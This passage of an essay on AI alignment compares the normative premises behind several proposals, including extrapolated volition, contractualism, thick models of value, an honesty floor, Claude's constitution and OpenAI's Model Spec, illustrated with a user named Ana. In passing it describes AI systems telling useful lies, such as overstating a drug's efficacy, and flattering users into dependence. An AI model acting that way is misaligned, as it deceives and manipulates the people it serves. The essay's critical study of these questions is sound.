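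| Political posts made them angrier. | Anger can be a fitting response to injustice. |
| They wanted AI companions more. | If a companion is cheap and always available, the new wish is easy to satisfy. |

Sharma and colleagues try to avoid imposing a standard by judging each person's actions against that person's own values, which they think people have to discover for themselves. This is less paternalistic than using a list of what is good for everyone, but it assumes that living by your own values is good for you. They also count false beliefs as a loss, though someone who gets great comfort from a false belief might disagree. Fang and colleagues, like Kirk and colleagues, used standard questionnaires about things such as loneliness. Their trials didn't establish that loneliness is bad, but hardly anyone will object to treating it that way.

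The standard matters most when a product has mixed effects. Suppose a flattering chatbot cheers Ana up for twenty minutes every evening but lowers her satisfaction with her friends by 0.19 points out of seven, the difference Ibrahim and colleagues found. A larger trial could measure both effects more precisely, but the chatbot's developers would still have to decide how many cheerful evenings would make up for that loss.

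## Which normative premises do current proposals rely on?

To make that decision, the developers need a premise about what a chatbot ought to do for its users. AI researchers have proposed several such general premises, and Anthropic and OpenAI have written their own into the documents they use in training.

### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applies something like Railton's idea of a fully informed self to all of humanity. The AI would need facts about human minds and how they develop. The bridge premise is that a powerful AI ought to do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed.

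The AI's builders supply this premise, and Yudkowsky defended it as a way to avoid imposing their other values on everyone. A machine fixed to the values of ancient Athens might have preserved slavery forever, whereas extrapolation leaves room for people to outgrow their mistakes.

But the builders also have to say what the conditions mean. They must decide, for example, whether the better-informed Ana should know only the facts about sleep or also what it is like to be each of the people her choices affect. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that every method of correcting people's preferences depends on judgments like this, because preferences don't determine what counts as "full information". Yudkowsky's answer to this problem was to extrapolate people's wishes the way they would want them extrapolated. That would let people correct the procedure later,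 but the builders need a first procedure to find out how people would correct it, and a different first procedure might lead to different corrections.

Another objection, from Kazeev and Phan (2026) in *Position*, is that even an idealised humanity might endorse the wrong things. People stay motivated partly by overestimating their abilities, so a wiser humanity might approve of kind lies, and the AI would then tell those lies. This should worry anyone who thinks such lies would be wrong even if everyone approved of them with full knowledge. Yudkowsky could ask how Kazeev and Phan know better than an idealised humanity that knows more and has thought longer.

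### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should do what a good assistant does. They think developers already train models this way but describe it incorrectly. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally like it, so their choices are evidence about the standard that the model is really being trained to meet.

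According to their sketch, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants or which of two hard-to-compare options is better, but helps the person make an informed choice. It also respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and it may refuse to harm others. At one in the morning, such an assistant would probably remind Ana of her meeting. Whether it should then play the episode is less clear, since respect for her autonomy favours playing it but respect for her lasting values may not. The authors expect society to settle such questions by negotiation.

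Their bridge premise is therefore that an AI system ought to follow the norms for its role that the people it affects would accept in a fair negotiation. The relevant facts include what people want, what harms them and which norms they already live by. Their argument for the premise is partly practical. People who will never agree on how to rank every outcome can often agree on rules, and self-interested companies are more likely to accept rules that benefit them too than to build a machine that serves everyone impartially.

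Proponents of agreement also think it protects people whose interests would be outweighed if preferences were added up. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. If developers add up these preferences, the model should generate the stories. In a negotiation, the writers could have a veto, on the grounds that respecting people includes taking their ownership claims seriously.

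One difficulty is that the people affected may not agree. Proponents reply that disagreement often does little harm, because people can use separate systems when their choices barely affect anyone else. Where a system could seriously harm others, they hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. Where nobody has negotiated anything, developers could use the norms that people *would* accept.

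The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's 1970s objection to John Rawls also applies to this last suggestion: a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A gym can't charge you a membership fee just because you would have joined if asked. The fact that people would accept an arrangement may be evidence that it is fair, but then the reason to follow it is its fairness, not consent, which nobody has actually given. The paper seems to accept something like this, since it favours standards that developers can justify to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject.

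The word "reasonably" also helps them answer Kazeev and Phan, who warn that negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. A family could reasonably reject a housing rule that excludes them because of their caste, however many of their neighbours support it. But to apply this test, someone has to judge which objections are reasonable, and the negotiators' preferences can't determine that.

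### Agreement on a budget

Contractualism is the view that norms get their authority from an agreement among the people they bind. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask how an AI could follow it when there is no time to negotiate. Their ideal is the agreement that rational, fully informed people would reach without deception, manipulation or coercion if each expected to do better than under their best alternative. The bridge premise is that an AI ought to approximate this agreement as well as its resources allow. To do so, it can follow an existing rule, imagine what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation.

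To choose among these methods, Levine and colleagues suggest maximising the expected value of

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C

where Δu₁ is how much the first person gains compared with not cooperating, and C is the cost of using the method. The product comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. Suppose Ana plays her episodes aloud and her neighbour, who drives a school bus, bangs on the wall. We can measure two arrangements against that baseline:

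| Arrangement | Ana's gain | Neighbour's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence from ten, as the building's rule requires | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Headphones, though Ana still laughs out loud | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |

Silence scores higher if the gains are added, but headphones score higher if they are multiplied, because a product is small when anyone gains very little. If we subtract 1 for looking up the rule and 3 for simulating a negotiation, the rule is worth 9 − 1 = 8 and the negotiation 20 − 3 = 17, so the assistant should simulate the negotiation.

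However, the formula's recommendation can depend on the units used to measure people's gains. Economists like Nash's product because they don't need to compare one person's gains with another's. If we measured Ana's gains in units ten times as large, headphones would still have the higher product, by 2 to 0.9. But once we subtract the costs, the rule is worth −0.1 and the negotiation −1, so the assistant should now follow the rule, even though nothing about Ana or her neighbour has changed. Developers who use the formula have to decide how much people's gains are worth in computing time, which is another normative choice.

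Levine and colleagues tested part of the idea on 240 invented cases for AI agents. In one type of case, an agent has to decide whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when it can't reach the owner. In the hard cases, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to rely on rules did well on easy cases and badly on hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to decide which method each case needed fell in between on both accuracy and answer length.

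The researchers labelled the right answers themselves, based on the agreement the parties would supposedly reach, so accuracy measures how well a model reasons like a contractualist. Someone who thinks nobody should open another person's file without asking would mark the same answers differently.

A more basic objection is that an agreement can benefit both sides and still reflect how much worse off one of them would be without it. Suppose Ana negotiates with the company that runs her assistant. The company would hardly notice if she left, but she would be miserable without her series, so she would gain from almost any terms and might accept very poor ones. Ruling out coercion and manipulation doesn't solve this, because nobody has to threaten or trick her into accepting them. Levine and colleagues allow for a different ideal, such as terms that nobody could reasonably reject, and *Beyond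 Preferences* mentions a fair starting position. Either would help, but only by adding a norm about fairness to the premise about agreement.

### Which wants count as values?

Edelman and colleagues think that preferences and ordinary prose both put too few limits on what counts as a value. A person's recorded preferences include cravings and the effects of social pressure along with what the person cares about. An AI can't determine from a written principle such as "be helpful" whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. The researchers propose "thick models of value", which set stricter limits. For example, such a model might require that a value be part of living well and not just a means to something else, or that people use it to justify what they do.

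Their main example is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot asked people how ChatGPT should answer difficult questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer. Some people who had first favoured "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up describing considerations such as whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and an algorithm used these judgments to find the values that people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

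The bridge premise is that AI systems and the institutions around them ought to serve what people value in this restricted sense. Edelman and colleagues include institutions because a company can turn a user's wish for connection into "daily active users" and then into revenue, even if its AI does exactly what the company wants. They defend the restriction by comparing it to grammar, which limits how we can form sentences without determining what we say. They deny that the restriction imposes any one view of the good life.

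The abortion example makes this hard to accept. Someone who answers "as it says in the Bible" may mean that scripture has settled the matter, whatever the girl or her mentors think. An interviewer who turns this into a concern about access to mentors has changed its content as well as its form. Edelman and colleagues can reply that the participants endorsed the new description, and that people often use slogans in place of a more considered view. That is a good reason to ask people what they mean by a slogan, but it doesn't justify leaving out the original answer when someone stands by it after reflection.

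The method could still help Ana's developers. If she says she wants to be healthier, her assistant could ask what she hopes to do with the extra energy instead of maximising her hours of sleep. But Ana may value both stories and being rested for their own sake. The developers would then need the judgments about wisdom, and a premise that the value most people consider wiser ought to take priority. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models remain mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

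### A floor under preferences

Kazeev and Phan start from principles, as Kim, Hooker and Donaldson do in their hybrid method. They argue that aggregated preferences are the wrong target because many widely held values are harmful. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In one survey, fewer than half of people in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. Some of their other figures are weaker evidence. For example, 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can agree with this without approving of it.

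Kazeev and Phan would hold every AI system to a minimum standard instead of matching such values. The system's objective is competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, and its constraints are factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may not break a constraint to get a better result, and it can refuse if no answer satisfies all three. Beyond this minimum, it should adapt to local conventions and to reasonable disagreements, such as those over how far people should rely on their families in old age.

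They argue that honesty has to be a constraint because a system that aims only at good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. For example, it might exaggerate how well a drug works to make a patient more likely to keep taking it. The AI may choose which facts to emphasise, as an honest doctor would, but it may not make them up. Their standard for persuasion is looser than one might expect, since it lets the AI write a sales pitch as long as it doesn't invent a testimonial. They admit that this is partly a concession to what customers will tolerate.

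The bridge premise is that an AI ought to meet these standards whatever people prefer. Kazeev and Phan give three arguments for it. People say they want accurate and honest AI, even though they often reward flattery. AI companies already train for these qualities. And almost any plan is more likely to succeed with accurate information and predictable rules.

Critics say the floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each standard has an external benchmark. We can check a forecast against what happens, and a model's stated confidence against its internal probabilities, without asking what anybody prefers. They think attitudes to bribery or the roles of men and women have no such benchmark.

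This reply shows that we can measure whether a system meets the floor, but not that the system ought to meet it, since we can measure the hours Ana watches just as objectively. The argument about plans is more promising, but like Kornblith's argument for true beliefs, it works equally well for a company that wants to keep Ana up.

The floor may also permit some of what Kazeev and Phan most want to exclude. They note that parents may lawfully hit their children at home in over 130 jurisdictions. Suppose a father in one of them asks how to use physical punishment to make his son obedient. An honest, accurate answer would mention the harm it does. But Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the user's goal, and his goal is obedience. They do allow for safety limits on lawful requests, and they could add that the AI must protect the child, but that requirement would be a moral premise that doesn't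 follow from the four standards.

For Ana, the floor rules out a fake lost connection. It leaves open whether the assistant should openly refuse the episode or play it.

### What developers tell their models

Askell and Carlsmith describe Claude's constitution as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude. The January 2026 version, which covers Anthropic's general-access models, tells Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to flatter people or encourage them to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. They want people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend who is good for them.

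They also warn against paternalism. If a legal activity would endanger only the person asking for help, Claude should generally favour that person's autonomy over their welfare. So Claude would probably mention Ana's meeting and then play the episode. The relevant facts include her situation, what she would endorse, and what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. The bridge premise is that Claude ought to help people out of care for their wellbeing while respecting their right to decide.

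Subject to its order of authority, OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells the assistant not to be sycophantic and to point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, then respect the user's decision. In October 2025 OpenAI added a rule that the assistant should support people's ties to the wider world, even if they see it as a companion, and should avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The experiments on warm chatbots give this rule some support if we agree that a growing wish for AI companions is bad.

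The documents differ more in what they say about ethics itself. OpenAI's rules get their authority from their place in the order of precedence, and the Model Spec doesn't derive them from a theory of ethics. Askell and Carlsmith discuss the nature of ethics but decline to take a position on it. They use words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever people ordinarily mean by them, whatever the true account of those meanings turns out to be. They say ethics may be objective, or may depend on attitudes or culture, and they want Claude to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility it would bring to open questions of fact.

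Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, points out that Joe Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, is a moral anti-realist. An anti-realist can sincerely hold that Claude ought to care about people, though some readers may be alarmed that one is helping to shape an AI's conscience. A realist could still be wrong about what morality requires, and would need the same bridge premise as an anti-realist to get from facts about Ana to what Claude should do.

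Who should supply that premise is a more serious question. Anthropic and OpenAI choose the norms in their documents because they control the models, but that control doesn't make the norms legitimate. Anthropic explains the reasons for its instructions at length, so outsiders can criticise them. *Beyond Preferences* implies that this isn't enough, because it argues that the people affected should also help negotiate the norms. Until they do, a company still has to train its model on something, which justifies a provisional document but not leaving users out of later revisions.

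### Errors we may have inherited

All of these proposals use human judgment somewhere, and evolution helped to shape it. Dale and Saad (2024) consider what this implies in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapting an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have good reason to hold it. According to an evolutionary debunking argument, our values are unjustified for a similar reason, because they were shaped by natural selection, which favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally correct.

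As with Luis's gold stars, a value's history alone doesn't imply that the value is mistaken. The argument also needs the norm that we shouldn't rely on a belief-forming process that wasn't tracking the truth, so it doesn't derive an "ought" from facts alone either.

Dale and Saad regard arguments against all our values at once as the least plausible kind. Narrower arguments, such as those against our tendency to favour our own group or species, are harder to dismiss, and they bear on every proposal here. An extrapolated humanity might drop values after learning where they came from. In a negotiation, these arguments could affect whose preferences count and even which procedures seem fair, since our sense of fairness may have evolved because it helped people cooperate. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that evolution fitted human values to short-term survival and tribal life, but they defend their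 floor partly by appealing to people's aspirations, which evolution also influenced.

One reply, following Sharon Street (2006), is that moral truth depends on our attitudes, so evolution had no independent truth to miss. This theory would protect our values from the general argument, but Dale and Saad point out that it could itself be an evolved mistake. A particular value could also fail the theory's own test if we would give it up once we had all the facts.

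They don't recommend building an AI that revises its values whenever it encounters such an argument. An AI that learned to distrust tribal feelings might then stop valuing friends and family. They think it is safer for a powerful AI to change its values too little than too much, as long as people can correct it.

To achieve this, they suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only with broad agreement. For a small test, developers could set up three copies of GPT-4 as a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common-sense morality. They would give all three made-up evidence that our belief that early death is bad is an evolutionary accident. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against would block the killing.

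The design is sensible where doing nothing is safe, but Dale and Saad acknowledge that it is poorly suited to highway driving. Someone also has to decide which outlooks the parliament includes and how much agreement it requires. Those decisions depend on human values, which may include the errors the parliament is supposed to catch.

### From a principle to a case

Developers with a well-justified premise still have to apply it. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that general principles seldom determine what to do in particular cases. He discusses work by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, who checked whether stated principles agreed on which answer was better in a set of comparisons. In a large share of the comparisons, the principles conflicted or gave no clear guidance. Raters still had to choose an answer, and the dataset records their choice but not the reason for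 it. A company can then describe its model as trained on its principles even though raters made many of the decisions.

"Care about Ana's wellbeing and respect her autonomy" is a principle of this kind. The assistant could play the episode, decline, or ask about the morning, and each response gives the principle a different meaning in practice. Razeghi adds that developers may overlook these differences if they test a model only by having it judge answers written in advance. Suppose the test contains two kinds of answer, but the assistant usually gives a third:

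| | Plays the episode | Declines | Asks about the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the test | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Answers Ana gets | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The total variation distance between the two rows is half the sum of the differences, or ½ × (40 + 40 + 80) = 80 percentage points. The rate of bad answers in the test can differ from the rate Ana experiences by at most this much. If every question about her morning is a nagging one, the test won't detect it.

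More detailed principles would need interpreting too. It is better to interpret a rule by its purpose, as Levine and colleagues propose. If a sign reads "emergency vehicles only", an ordinary car carrying a surgeon to the emergency should still be let through, and perhaps an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend should not. This works well when people agree on the purpose. But Luis and Mei could accept the same sentence about wellbeing and autonomy and still disagree about whether its purpose is mainly to protect Ana from the company or from herself.

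Razeghi compares the problem to law, where judges may use discretion if they give reasons that others can review. He wants developers to record why one principle outweighed another, so that people can challenge the decision. The decision would still depend on a value judgment, but people could find out who made it.

### The premises side by side

| Proposal | Facts used | Bridge premise | Source of authority |
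|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition (Yudkowsky) | Human minds and how they would develop | A powerful AI ought to do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. | Humanity's idealised wishes, under conditions the builders choose |
| Role norms (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*) | People's wants, harms and existing norms | An AI ought to follow norms for its role that those affected would accept. | Fair agreement, actual or hypothetical |
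| Contractualism with limited resources (Levine and colleagues) | Each party's gains, and the cost of working them out | An AI ought to approximate the agreement that would benefit everyone. | Hypothetical agreement among rational, informed people |
| Thick models of value (Edelman and colleagues) | What people attend to in choosing, and which values they judge wiser | AI systems and institutions ought to serve values, as distinct from mere preferences. | The people consulted, within a format researchers design |
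| A floor (Kazeev and Phan) | Outcomes, and checks of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness | An AI ought to meet these standards whatever people prefer. | Aspirations people share, and the usefulness of the standards for almost any goal |
| Claude's constitution (Askell and Carlsmith) | Users' requests, goals and wellbeing, and what they would endorse | Claude ought to help people out of care for them while respecting their choices. | Anthropic, which publishes its reasons |
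| Model Spec (OpenAI) | Instructions, users' broader goals and signs of harm | The assistant ought to follow instructions within an order of authority and set limits. | OpenAI, then developers, then users |
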